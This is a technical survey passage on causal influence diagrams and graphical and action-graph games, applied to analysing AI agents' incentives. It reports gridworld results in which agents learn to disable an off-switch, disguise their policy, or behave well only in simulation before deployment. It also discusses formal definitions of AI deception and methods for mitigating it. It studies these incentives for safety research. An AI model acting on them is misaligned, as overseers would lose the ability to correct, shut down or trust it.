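A diagram can also include the learning algorithm, so its predictions can be tested on trained agents. Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied reinforcement learning when a person may override the agent's actions. The decision in their diagram is the agent's whole policy, and an information edge runs to it from the rule for overriding, because the agent may learn that rule during training. They drew a different version for each algorithm, based on what that algorithm takes into account when updating the policy. They then compared the predictions with the behaviour of agents trained in gridworlds, simple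 environments where a program moves around a small board.

- Black-box optimisation, which searches for whichever whole policy scores best, should give the agent reason both to disable its off-switch and to disguise its policy.
- Q-learning, which values each action on the assumption that the agent's best actions will follow, should do neither.
- A version of the SARSA algorithm that learns from the actions carried out after any override should disable the switch but not disguise the policy.

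The trained agents behaved as the diagrams predicted. In another environment, where an agent had to behave well in a simulation before its designers would deploy it, black-box optimisers behaved well in the simulation and badly afterwards. These results support the claim that an analyst can derive an algorithm's incentives from its structure. They are weaker evidence about large models, because the predictions assume that training comes close to the optimum, which can happen in a gridworld but is the assumption most in doubt elsewhere.

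### More than one decision

Most agents that safety researchers worry about make long sequences of decisions. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision tests to such agents, and find drawbacks in both.

An analyst can study one decision at a time and treat the policies for all the others as fixed. This is often unrealistic, because giving the agent more information or control at one decision usually gives it reason to act differently at others. The analyst can instead treat the choice of the whole policy as a single decision, but this works only for a single agent and can't show which decision an incentive belongs to. For a system that plays Pong, the diagram would admit a control incentive on the ball's position throughout the game, without showing which paddle movements control it.

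van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, deal with several decisions directly, though only for value of information. Their test erases nonrequisite information edges one at a time and repeats the check after each step, because erasing one edge can make another useless. The order doesn't affect the final diagram. An observation $X$ has positive value for decision $D$ in some model on the original diagram exactly when the edge $X\to D$ survives. Nilsson and Lauritzen had proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved it sound. The new result is that it is complete.

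For example, suppose a gardening system reads the weather forecast and writes itself a note, then later decides whether to water the lawn using both. The system will have the forecast anyway when it waters, so the note adds nothing, and the test erases the edge from the note to the watering decision. Only then can the test erase the edge from the forecast to the decision about what to write, because the note no longer affects the system's objective.

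Completeness is harder to prove for several decisions than for one. Useful information may have to pass through one decision to reach another, and the agent will pass it on only if it has a reason to. The proof therefore has to choose payoffs that reward each decision along the way, and those decisions may in turn need information that passes through yet another decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues organise the resulting sets of paths into a "tree of systems".

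The theorem applies only to *soluble* diagrams, in which the agent can choose its decision rules in some order without needing to know the rules for the earlier decisions. The formal condition uses the same d-separation check as strategic relevance in games. With the decisions in order $D^1,\dots,D^n$ and a node $\Pi^j$ attached to each decision $D^j$ to represent its rule, it requires

$$\{\Pi^j : j<i\}\perp \big(\mathbf U\cap \mathrm{Desc}_{D^i}\big)\mid D^i,\mathrm{Pa}_{D^i}\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

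An agent that remembers all its past decisions and observations always satisfies this condition, and so do some forgetful agents. But the gardening system fails it if it no longer has the forecast when it waters and must rely on the note. The note's meaning then depends on the rule the system used to write it, and the best writing rule depends on how the system will read it. So agents that clear their memory and leave themselves messages can easily fall outside the theorem.

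The theorem also doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions, because the test gives false positives there. Suppose an agent makes a decision $D$ and then a decision $D'$, and both affect its utility. The edge from $D$ to $D'$ passes the test, but knowing $D$ never helps, because the agent can settle on one best value for $D$ in advance and choose $D'$ to suit it.

A 2020 paper by Lee and Bareinboim, cited by Everitt and colleagues, also gives a criterion for which observations matter when there are several decisions. These works give no equivalent for response and control incentives, and the forum post lists general definitions and tests for them as future research. Everitt and colleagues suggest that, until then, an analyst can rely on the single-decision tests as long as no other mechanism in the diagram adapts to the change. Announcing a personality test in the job-market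 game breaks that condition, because workers stop going to university when they hear of it.

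## Incentives when several agents adapt to one another

Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for safe AI involve several agents. The case for causal games therefore depends on how well they handle incentives when other agents adapt. Such adaptation can make an incentive shrink, vanish or change sign.

### Naming the equilibrium

The simplest way to extend an incentive concept to games is to apply it at an equilibrium. The analyst solves the game, fixes every policy except agent $i$'s, and checks whether agent $i$ has the incentive in the single-agent model that remains. Since a game can have many equilibria, Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent has an incentive in *some* rational outcome or in *all* of them. The answer also depends on the solution concept, the rule for deciding which policy profiles count as rational.

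In the job-market game, for example, the diagram allows the worker to have an instrumental control incentive on the hiring decision, because a path runs from *university* through *hiring* to the worker's utility. To check whether the worker has this incentive in a particular equilibrium, we compare the worker's payoff with what the same worker would get if the system treated them as though they had made the other choice about university.

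- In the half-and-half equilibrium, a hard-working graduate gets 4, and would get 3 if the system treated them as a non-graduate. The incentive is present.
- In the everyone-goes equilibrium, the same graduate gets 4, and would get at most 2. The incentive is present.
- In the no-university equilibrium, a worker gets 5, and would get $5q$ if the system treated them as a graduate, where $q$ is the probability that it would hire one. The incentive is present unless $q=1$.

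The worker therefore has the incentive in some equilibria but not in all, even if we require trembling-hand perfection.

Other games have the same problem on a larger scale. The deterrence game in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* has eight Nash equilibria when drawn as a MAID. The paper picks one, in which the deterring side sends an explicit message if its capabilities are strong and a vague one otherwise, and then computes the effect of an intervention. The result holds for that equilibrium and may differ for the other seven.

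If a game has no equilibrium of the chosen kind, any claim about *every* such equilibrium is trivially true, and so is the opposite claim. This can happen with forgetful agents. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, an equilibrium exists only if such an agent can toss one coin and use the result for both of its decisions. An analyst studying a system that loses its memory between decisions should therefore check that an equilibrium exists before claiming that something holds in every equilibrium.

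*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses a version of the mechanised model in which functions replace the rationality relations, so an indifferent agent has one definite response. In the job-market game, this would fix the value of $q$. The model can still have several solutions, because the mechanisms may depend on each other in a loop.

### Information that hurts the agent who receives it

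An extra observation can make an agent worse off in every equilibrium, as in the following game. $X$ is the result of a fair coin flip. Agent 2 chooses *Safe* or *Play*. If it chooses Safe, both agents get 1. If it chooses Play, agent 1 guesses $X$. If the guess is right, agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets −4; if it is wrong, agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets 8.

Suppose first that agent 1 can't see the coin. Its guess is right half the time, so each agent's expected payoff after Play is 2. That is more than the payoff of 1 from Safe, so agent 2 chooses Play.

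Now suppose that agent 1 sees the coin and agent 2 knows this. Let $c$ be the probability that agent 1's guess is right. Agent 2 expects

$$-4c+8(1-c)=8-12c$$

from Play, which beats Safe only if $c<\tfrac{7}{12}$. But if agent 2 played with any positive probability, agent 1's best plan would be to guess right every time, and Play would then cost agent 2 4. So agent 2 chooses Safe in every Nash equilibrium, and agent 1 gets 1.

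Finally, suppose that agent 1 sees the coin in secret. Agent 2 still plays, and agent 1 gets 4.

| Agent 1's view of the coin | Agent 2's choice | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Play | 2 | 2 |
| sees it, and agent 2 knows | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| sees it in secret | Play | 4 | −4 |

Knowing the coin's outcome is worth +2 to agent 1 if it is secret and −1 if it is common knowledge. Neither value depends on which equilibrium we pick, because agent 1's payoff is the same in all of them.

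To apply the single-agent test, we can draw agent 1 as always writing down a guess, which counts only if agent 2 chooses Play. *X* has an arrow into agent 1's utility, so the diagram admits value of information for *X*. If we fix agent 2's policy at Play, the value of observing *X* is 2. This is correct when agent 1 observes *X* secretly, but when the observation is announced, its true value is negative.

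Seeing the coin hurts agent 1 because it can't credibly promise to leave some of that information unused. If it could publicly commit to guessing right with a probability just below 7/12, agent 2 would play and agent 1 would get almost 2⅓, which is more than it gets without seeing the coin. A noisy view of the coin has the same effect without any commitment. Suppose both agents know that agent 1 sees a signal that is right with probability $s$, where $s$ is at least ½. Agent 1's payoff is $4s$, which rises from 2 at $s = ½$ until $s$ reaches 7/12, and then the payoff drops to 1 and stays there.

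The game also shows that response incentives don't have a single natural extension. When agent 2 knows that agent 1 sees the coin, agent 1's plan must be right at least 7/12 of the time in every Nash equilibrium, since otherwise agent 2 would play, and such a plan has to depend on the coin. But once agent 2 has chosen Safe, all plans earn agent 1 the same payoff, so a plan that ignores the coin is also a best response. Agent 1 therefore has no response incentive in any equilibrium if the term means that every best response depends on $X$, but it has one if the term means that agent 1's policy depends on $X$ in every equilibrium. For a single agent in a fixed environment, the two readings agree whenever "equilibrium" means an optimal policy, so the original definition doesn't settle which to use.

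The mechanised graph can identify some cases where information is harmless. Suppose an agent has one decision and the diagram includes the new observation. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision rule to any other agent's rule, the others' rational choices are the same with and without the observation. The observation then can't hurt the agent as long as the others stay in the same equilibrium. This follows from the definition of relevance. The coin game doesn't meet the condition, because agent 1's guess affects agent 2's payoff and so an arrow runs from agent 1's rule to agent 2's.

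### What game theorists have proved about the value of information

The statistician David Blackwell proved that adding noise to a signal can't help a lone decision-maker. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give two reasons why this doesn't carry over to games. First, a game may have several equilibria before and after the change, with no obvious way to pair them up. Second, all the players may react to the change, including those who receive no new information.

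Their example is a market with two producers of the same good. If both choose their output at once, they earn the same profit. If one chooses first and the other sees the choice, the leader produces more and the follower produces less. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. When the firms choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. With a leader, the outputs are 6 and 3, the price is 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. In a causal game, the two versions differ only by an information edge from the leader's decision to the follower's, which lowers the follower's profit by 7.

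Bertschinger and colleagues avoid the problem of pairing equilibria by studying very small changes. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a game, including the probabilities that govern a player's signal. Let $V(\theta)$ be the player's expected utility along one chosen family of equilibria, and $f(\theta)$ the amount of information in the signal. For a small change in the direction $\delta\theta$, the marginal value of information is

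$$\frac{\langle \nabla V,\ \delta\theta\rangle}{\langle \nabla f,\ \delta\theta\rangle},$$

which is the change in utility per unit of extra information. They prove that this value can be negative in generically every game, unless the analyst restricts which changes are allowed. They also derive conditions under which some change would leave all the players with less information and higher expected utility.

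The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Unless $V$ and $f$ increase in exactly the same direction, some small change will raise one and lower the other. This can happen even to a lone agent, if its signal becomes more informative about something irrelevant and less informative about something that matters. Blackwell's result still holds, because such a change does more than remove noise. The theorem doesn't determine whether a particular new observation, such as a view of the coin, will help or hurt. An analyst needs the payoffs to work that out.

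Researchers also disagree about how to measure the value of information. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines it as a ratio of payoffs. In one of its examples, a buyer should buy a good car and decline a bad one but can't tell which is which, so perfect information has a value of 2. If we divide agent 1's payoffs in the coin game the same way, the secret view of the coin is worth 2 and the announced view ½.

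### The assistance game

The best-known multi-agent proposal that Hammond and colleagues model is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game. A person and a robot work together and receive the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to infer this from the person's actions. Designers hope such a robot will defer to the person's wishes instead of pursuing a fixed goal.

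Their diagram covers three time steps. At each step both agents see the state and act, which produces a new state and a reward that only the person observes. A chance variable for the person's preferences has arrows into the person's actions and the rewards. To analyse the robot's second action, Hammond and colleagues assume that both first actions and the person's second action have already been taken. This leaves a diagram with a single decision, to which they apply the single-agent tests.

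- A path runs from the person's preferences through the person's second action to the robot's, and that action is a requisite observation. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on the preferences, as the designers would hope.
- A path runs from the robot's action through the next state to the next reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. The robot needs this incentive to be of any use.

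The assumption about past actions removes the part of the problem that makes it a game. How much the person's action reveals depends on the person's policy, and a sensible policy depends on how the robot will interpret the action. Suppose the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee and can point left or right. The robot sees the gesture and serves a drink, and both get 1 if it is the drink the person wants and 0 otherwise.

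In one equilibrium, the person points left for tea and right for coffee, and the robot serves accordingly. Both get a payoff of 1, and every optimal policy for the robot responds to the person's preference. Another equilibrium uses the opposite code. In a third, the person always points left and the robot always serves tea. Both then have an expected payoff of ½, and neither can do better by changing policy alone. The robot has no response incentive on the preference there.

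Because the two agents share a payoff, it is reasonable to consider only the equilibria that are best for both, and the incentive is present in all of those. Shared payoffs also remove part of the problem in the coin game, since announcing a new observation can't lower the best joint result when the pair could agree to ignore it. However, these arguments concern the solution concept and don't follow from the diagram. A person who doesn't know that the robot is watching their gestures has no reason to point meaningfully, and the robot then has nothing to learn from.

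### Deception as a property of a game

Deception needs at least two agents, so single-agent diagrams can't fully express it. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined it for structural causal games in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, which refers only to how agents behave, and test two ways of preventing deception. An agent $S$ deceives an agent $T$ about a proposition if three conditions hold:

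1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision.
2. $T$ believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. $S$ does not believe it.

An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false. Roughly, an agent *intends* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning it would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Both definitions depend on counterfactuals, so they need a structural causal game.

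The paper's main example is a war game. $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and knows which. $S$ defends or retreats, then $T$ sees this and decides whether to attack. $S$ gets 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. $T$ gets 1 for attacking a weak $S$ or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

In the equilibrium that the paper analyses, $S$ always defends and $T$ attacks only if $S$ retreats. When $S$ is weak, $T$ therefore does not attack. $T$ would make the same choice if it saw that $S$ was strong, but would attack if it saw that $S$ was weak, so $T$ falsely believes that $S$ is strong. If $T$ were certain not to attack, $S$ would switch to the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak, so $S$ intends $T$'s decision not to attack. A weak $S$ knows that it is weak, so all three conditions hold. Bluffing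 raises $S$'s expected utility from 2.8 to 2.9 and lowers $T$'s from 1 to 0.9.

"Deceives" may be too strong a word here. Nine in ten opponents are strong, so $T$ would refrain from attacking even if it saw nothing. A weak $S$ that defends avoids correcting a mistake that $T$ would make anyway. The definition still counts this as deception because it compares $S$'s policy with an honest one under which $T$ would learn the truth.

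Whether $S$ counts as deceptive also depends on the equilibrium. In another Nash equilibrium, $S$ always retreats because $T$ would attack any $S$ that defends. A weak $S$ then does what the honest policy prescribes, so it is much harder to call it deceptive.

Sahbane and colleagues compare two remedies. A *path-specific objective* removes the arrow from $S$'s decision to $T$'s during training, so that $S$ has no reason to influence $T$. *Shielding* starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better one only if a check of every possible situation finds no deception.

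In the war game, shielding and the path-specific objective both produce the best honest policy, while an agent trained without either learns to bluff. In a second game, $T$ bets on which of three values a hidden variable has, and $S$ knows the answer. $S$ gains when $T$ bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. Shielding again finds the best honest policy. The path-specific objective fails because $S$ can gain only by influencing $T$. Removing the arrow prevents helpful influence as well as deception, so $S$ learns nothing and $T$ receives no useful signal.

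These results come from toy games, and Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal policies are easy to find without training. A more serious limitation for multi-agent analysis is that they hold $T$'s policy fixed throughout. This is harmless in their games, because bluffs are rare enough that $T$'s best response is the same whether or not $S$ bluffs.

If $S$ were strong only 40% of the time, a trained $S$ would learn to exploit a $T$ that always trusted defenders by bluffing whenever it was weak. If $T$ can adapt, then in one equilibrium a weak $S$ bluffs two times in three and $T$ attacks half of all defenders. The definition of belief is then awkward to apply, because $T$ acts as though a defender is strong only half the time.

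Ward and colleagues later returned to the definition of intention in *The Reasons That Agents Act* (2024). *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) covers games in which agents lack full information about the game itself.

### How far the graphical tests reach

When several agents adapt to one another, s-reachability is the proved graphical test for whether one decision rule matters to another. The tests for whether an agent wants to know, respond to or control a particular variable are proved only for a single agent. In 2023 Hammond and colleagues named extending incentive concepts to several agents as their priority for future work. They called it "by no means trivial" and gave negative value of information as an example of the difficulty.

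As of October 2026, there still appears to be no published sound and complete test for response or control incentives among agents that adapt to one another. The software library that Fox describes in his 2024 thesis computes incentives only for single-agent diagrams, although it can also search a MAID for the reasoning patterns that Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal defined in 2007, such as signalling and manipulation. The proof in *MONA* (2025) applies the single-decision test for control incentives to one action at a time.

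Until there is one, an analyst has to check for the incentive one equilibrium at a time. Solving the game requires the probabilities and payoffs, so much of the diagram's appeal is lost. The diagram can still rule out some incentives without solving the game. If no directed path runs from an agent's decision through $X$ to its utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $X$ in any equilibrium, because the single-agent test is sound whatever policies the others follow.

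In a game, even this negative result covers only influence along directed paths from an agent's action. In the coin game, agent 2 doesn't see agent 1's guess before choosing, so no directed path leads from the guess to agent 2's choice, and the test correctly finds no control incentive on that choice. Yet agent 1 would gain by influencing the choice, and could do so by committing to guess right less than 7/12 of the time and letting agent 2 know. This influence runs through the two agents' decision rules, and only the mechanised graph shows it. An AI system whose behaviour others can study in advance may have this kind of influence, and an analyst who looks only at the paths from its actions will miss it.

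## Graphical games and action-graph games

An analyst who checks for an incentive one equilibrium at a time has to solve the game. With more than a handful of agents, this is feasible only if the payoffs have some structure to exploit. Graphical games and action-graph games exploit payoff locality, so they can describe games too large for any computer to store as a payoff table.

### Graphical games

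Kearns, Littman and Singh, in *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (2013, first published in 2001), define a graphical game by an undirected graph with one node per agent, together with one payoff table per agent. The neighbourhood $N_i$ of agent $i$ consists of $i$ itself and every agent that shares an edge with it. If $\mathbf x$ lists everyone's actions and $\mathbf x_{N_i}$ only those in the neighbourhood, the payoff is

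$$M_i(\mathbf x)=M_i'(\mathbf x_{N_i}).$$

For example, a salesperson might compete only with salespeople in adjacent regions, or a computer might share its load only with the machines connected to it.

Suppose there are 20 agents with two actions each, and each agent's payoff depends on its own action and those of three others. Each agent's table then has $2^4=16$ entries, so the graphical game needs 320 entries, while the full payoff table needs $20\cdot 2^{20}$, or about 21 million. With 40 agents and neighbourhoods of the same size, the graphical game needs 640 entries and the full table about 44 trillion. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (Ortiz, 2014) gives the size of the graphical game as at most $nm^k$ and that of the full table as $nm^n$, for $n$ agents with $m$ actions and neighbourhoods of at most $k$ agents, including the agent itself. A graphical game can represent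 any normal-form game, because an analyst can draw an edge between every pair of agents, but it is then as large as the full table.

Kearns and colleagues also give a method for finding equilibria when the graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops. For example, suppose three people each choose to wear red or blue. Ann gets 1 if she matches Ben. Ben gets 1 for matching Ann and 2 for matching Cleo. Cleo gets 1 if she does not match Ben. The graph is a line with Ben in the middle, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the probabilities that Ann, Ben and Cleo wear red.

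1. Ann lists her best replies to Ben. She wears red if $b>\tfrac12$ and blue if $b<\tfrac12$, and any $a$ will do if $b=\tfrac12$.
2. Ben combines her list with his own best replies. He prefers red when $a+2c>\tfrac32$. If he always wears red, so does Ann, and red is a best reply for him as long as $c\ge\tfrac14$. If he always wears blue, he needs $c\le\tfrac34$. Leaning towards red without being certain requires $c=\tfrac14$, and leaning towards blue requires $c=\tfrac34$. An even coin toss requires $a+2c=\tfrac32$, which is possible for any $c$ from ¼ to ¾.
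3. Cleo looks for entries in Ben's list that fit her own best replies. If Ben leans towards red, she wears blue and $c=0$, which is not in his list. If he leans towards blue, $c=1$, which is not there either. Only the coin toss remains.
4. Cleo picks any $c$ from ¼ to ¾ and passes the choice back. Ben tosses his coin, and Ann sets $a=\tfrac32-2c$.

This finds all the equilibria, of which there are infinitely many here, and each agent considers only its own neighbours. On a computer, the lists can only cover a grid of probabilities, so the method finds approximate equilibria. Kearns and colleagues used a grid whose size grew like $2^k/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most an agent may gain by deviating. Ortiz shows that a size proportional to $k/\varepsilon$ is enough. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) reports an algorithm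 for trees whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of neighbours.

Finding an equilibrium is harder when the graph has loops. For arbitrary graphical games the problem is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. A game with a small description may therefore still be hard to solve.

### Action-graph games

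Graphical games save nothing when any agent might affect any other. Suppose ice cream vendors choose among four places along a beach, and each loses customers to rivals in the same or a neighbouring place. Every vendor could set up next to any other, so a graphical game has to join them all. But a vendor at the west end doesn't care how many rivals are at the east end. *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games*, in which Navin Bhat and Kevin Leyton-Brown introduced action-graph games in 2004, uses this example to show two kinds of structure that graphical games miss:

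- **Anonymity.** An agent's payoff depends on how many agents choose each action, but not on which agents they are.
- **Context-specific independence.** Whether one agent can affect another's payoff depends on the actions they choose.

In an action-graph game, the nodes are actions, and agents may share them. Each agent places a token on one of the actions open to it. An arrow from action $\beta$ to action $\alpha$ means that the number of tokens on $\beta$ affects the payoff of anyone who chose $\alpha$. An action can have an arrow to itself, as when vendors in the same place compete. If $\nu(\alpha)$ is the set of actions with arrows into $\alpha$, and $c(\beta)$ is the number of tokens on $\beta$, an agent who chooses $\alpha$ gets

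$$u^{\alpha}\big((c(\beta))_{\beta\in\nu(\alpha)}\big).$$

To find the size of such a game, consider an agent who has chosen $\alpha$, and let $I$ be the largest number of arrows into any action. Each of the other $n-1$ agents is on one of at most $I$ neighbouring actions or somewhere else, and only the counts matter. The number of possible counts is at most $\binom{n-1+I}{I}$. With $|A|$ different actions, Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat (2011), in *Action-Graph Games*, therefore bound the number of stored payoffs by

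$$|A|\binom{n-1+I}{I}=|A|\,\frac{(n-1+I)!}{(n-1)!\,I!}.$$

For 20 agents who share five actions, each with three incoming arrows, an action-graph game needs $5\cdot\binom{22}{3}=5\cdot 1540=7700$ payoff values. The table shows how much each kind of structure contributes.

| Representation of the game | Payoffs stored |
|---|---|
| full table | $20\cdot5^{20}\approx1.9\times10^{15}$ |
| graphical game, if anyone can affect anyone | the same |
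| counts of agents on all five actions | $5\cdot8855=44{,}275$ |
| counts on three neighbouring actions only | $5\cdot1540=7700$ |

Anonymity accounts for nearly all the reduction in payoffs here because there are few actions. With 50 actions, keeping counts for all of them would require about $1.7\times10^{18}$ payoffs, while limiting each action to three incoming arrows would keep the total at 77,000.

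Jiang and colleagues extend the notation with function nodes, which belong to no agent and calculate a number from the counts on other nodes. In one of their games, players decide where to open coffee shops on a grid of city blocks. A shop's payoff depends on the number of shops in its own block, in adjacent blocks and everywhere else. For each block, one function node counts the shops in adjacent blocks and another counts those everywhere else, so the block needs only three incoming arrows. With 80 players on a five-by-five grid, this representation needs about 2 million payoffs, while the full table would need $1.2\times10^{115}$.

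Any graphical game becomes an action-graph game of the same size if each agent gets its own set of action nodes. Action-graph games can therefore represent any graphical game and also capture anonymity and context-specific independence.

### Faster expected payoffs and equilibrium search

Saving space is useful only if an analyst can work with the compact form directly. The most important calculation is an agent's expected payoff from an action when the others randomise. In the game with 20 agents and five actions, the obvious method sums over every combination of the other 19 agents' actions, which gives $5^{19}$ or about $1.9\times10^{13}$ terms. Jiang and colleagues shorten this calculation in three steps.

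1. Merge all the actions that don't affect the chosen one into a single "elsewhere". Each other agent then has four options, which leaves $4^{19}$ or about $2.7\times10^{11}$ combinations.
2. Group together the combinations that give the same counts. There are only 1,540 groups, and every combination in a group gives the same payoff.
3. Find the probability of each group by adding one agent at a time. Before anyone has moved, all the counts are zero with probability 1. For each new agent, take every count reached so far, split its probability among the agent's four options and add up the results.

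The third step takes about 29,000 small updates in this example. It relies on the agents randomising independently, as they do in a Nash equilibrium.

This speeds up the search for equilibria, because standard methods calculate expected payoffs over and over. The continuation method, which Blum and colleagues adapted to graphical games and MAIDs, starts by giving each agent a bonus for one action, large enough to make the equilibrium obvious. The method then shrinks the bonuses to zero and follows the equilibrium as it moves. To find the direction of each step, it calculates how every agent's payoff from each action changes when another agent shifts probability towards some action. Each of these quantities is an expected payoff with two agents' actions fixed, so the same shortcuts apply.

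Jiang and colleagues timed two versions of each algorithm, one on the full table and one on the action graph. Both versions follow the same path and return the same equilibrium, so any difference in running time is due to the representation.

| Task | Full table | Action graph |
|---|---|---|
| expected payoff, coffee shops on a 5 × 5 grid | out of memory above 5 players | about 1 second with 80 players |
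| equilibrium, coffee shops on a 4 × 4 grid | out of memory above 5 players | within a day for most runs with 12 players |
| equilibrium, students choosing a subject and level of study | out of memory above 6 players | about 100 times faster with 6 players; 24 minutes on average with 16 |
| equilibrium by a second algorithm, 4 players and 16 actions | about 2 hours | about 3 minutes |

The machines had only 2 GB of memory each, but newer ones could not handle much larger games. On the five-by-five grid, a thousand times as much memory would allow only two more players.

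These gains reduce the computation in each step, but the number of steps can still be exponential. Jiang and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of an action-graph game is PPAD-complete, as it is for graphical games. They regard the problem's membership in PPAD as good news, because it lets an analyst convert the problem into finding an equilibrium of a two-player game whose size is polynomial in that of the action graph. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2009) gives an efficient approximation method for games that have only a few types of agent and whose action graphs are close to being trees.

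### Position auctions

The most thorough application is to the auctions in which search engines sell advertising. Advertisers bid for positions on a results page and pay for each click. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions*, asked why the large search engines had all settled on the weighted generalised second-price auction. This design ranks each advertisement by its bid multiplied by a quality score, which represents how likely users are to click on it. Each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position.

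In an ad auction, any bidder can outbid any other, so a graphical game would have to connect every pair of bidders. With ten bidders and ten possible bids each, it needs 100 billion payoffs, as many as the full table. An action graph needs far fewer because bidders don't care who outbids them or by how much. In a simple first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, a bidder's payoff from a given bid depends only on how many other bids are at least as high and how many are equal. That leaves at most 55 cases for each of the 100 combinations of bidder and bid, or 5,500 payoffs. Second-price auctions need one further function node per bid to find the price.

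Thompson and Leyton-Brown drew advertisers' preferences at random from 13 distributions based on seven published models. They took 200 samples from each and applied three auction designs, which gave 7,800 games with five bidders and 30 possible bids each. Solving them took about 15 months of processor time. The weighted second-price auction did best of the three on advertisers' total welfare and on the expected number of clicks. No design was clearly best on revenue. In one widely used model, the unweighted version earned about 1.2 times as much as the weighted one, but under either design, the best equilibrium earned at least twice as much as the worst.

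They also tested an assumption behind much of the earlier theory, which considered only envy-free equilibria, where no advertiser would rather have another's position at that position's price. When bids had to be whole increments, most games in the two basic models had no such equilibrium, although they often had hundreds or thousands of ordinary ones. In a weighted first-price auction, revenue varied by less than 0.1% between the best and worst equilibria in 97% of games, and worst-case revenue roughly matched the median for the weighted second-price auction. A seller who is uncertain how bidders will behave might care more about the range and the worst case than about the average.

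The study assumes that advertisers know one another's values. Thompson and Leyton-Brown defend this assumption by noting that advertisers can adjust their bids continuously in auctions that may run millions of times a day. The same payoffs would apply if advertisers left the bidding to programs that maximise the advertisers' profits, and the defence seems at least as plausible for programs as for people. However, the results don't predict which equilibrium a population of learning programs would reach, and the revenue depends on the equilibrium.

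### Groups of hundreds of AI agents

Analyses of AI incentives usually involve one or two agents, but developers can run many copies of a system at once, and a payoff table quickly becomes too large to use as the number of agents grows.

Suppose each of 1,200 agents decides whether to join a joint action or stay out, and its payoff depends on its own choice and on how many others join. The full payoff table has about $2\times10^{364}$ entries. An action graph needs 2,400, one for each combination of the two actions and the 1,200 possible numbers of others who join (0 to 1,199). An analyst could use it to calculate how many participants it takes for joining to be better than staying out, and whether an agent would gain by withdrawing from a group of a given size.

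Anonymity is a natural assumption when the agents are copies of one model with the same objective. But a one-shot game can't represent agents that read one another's messages and then revise their choices. Temporal action-graph games can represent sequences of moves, but they are more complicated.

### What payoff graphs can establish about incentives

Payoff-local models are well suited to finding which agents would gain by deviating, and by how much. Given everyone's strategies, an analyst calculates an agent's expected payoff from each of its actions and compares the highest with its current expected payoff. Doing this for every agent in the example with 20 agents and five actions takes 100 expected payoffs, or roughly three million small updates. Designers can use an agent's gain to set penalties, since it is the smallest penalty that would keep the agent from deviating.

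They also show whose actions can directly affect whose payoffs. If a graphical game has no edge between agents $i$ and $j$, then changing only $j$'s action can't affect $i$'s payoff, whatever values the payoff tables contain. Agent $i$ may still be affected indirectly, because a change in $j$'s behaviour can lead $j$'s neighbours to adapt, then their neighbours, and so on until the effects reach $i$.

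Action graphs support finer claims of the same kind, and can rule out more interests in other agents' actions than a causal diagram does. For example, a vendor at the west end of the beach gains nothing by persuading a rival to move from one distant place to another. An ordinary MAID's diagram can't show this because it needs an arrow from every vendor's decision to every vendor's utility.

Variables that are not actions are harder to handle. In the weighted auction, a higher quality score lets an advertiser win the same position with a lower bid, so a bidding program might have an incentive to raise its score by generating fake clicks. An analyst can solve the auction again with a higher score to see what the program would gain, but the score is only a number used to fill in the payoff tables. The model does not represent whether anything the program does affects the score.

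### Two causal models with one payoff table

The two recommender models, in which the user's opinion is either a means to clicks or a side effect, turn this difficulty into a proof. The recommender is the only agent and has two actions, and the number of clicks from each is the same in both models:

| Neutral posts | Polarising posts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |

Now suppose someone proposes a test for instrumental control incentives that takes only the payoff graph and its tables as input. Write $R(\mathcal M)$ for the payoff model that an analyst gets from a causal model $\mathcal M$ by keeping only the agents, actions and payoffs, and let $T$ be the test. Since

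$$R(\mathcal M_{\text{means}})=R(\mathcal M_{\text{side effect}}),$$

the test must return the same answer for both:

$$T\big(R(\mathcal M_{\text{means}})\big)=T\big(R(\mathcal M_{\text{side effect}})\big).$$

But the recommender has the incentive in the means model and not in the side-effect model, so any test that uses only the payoffs is wrong about one of them. More computing power wouldn't help, because the relevant fact was lost when the analyst wrote down the payoffs.

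The same argument applies to response incentives. In the football example, the recommender has four policies, which earn a click 90%, 50%, 50% and 10% of the time. These numbers are the same whether interest in football leads to subscription or the other way round, but the system responds to the user's interest only in the first case.

None of this matters for predicting behaviour in the current game, because equilibria depend only on payoffs. The loss matters once designers consider holding the user's opinion steady, which would change the payoff table only in the means model. A payoff model works with either the old table or the new one, but it does not determine which to use.

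### Adding nature as a player

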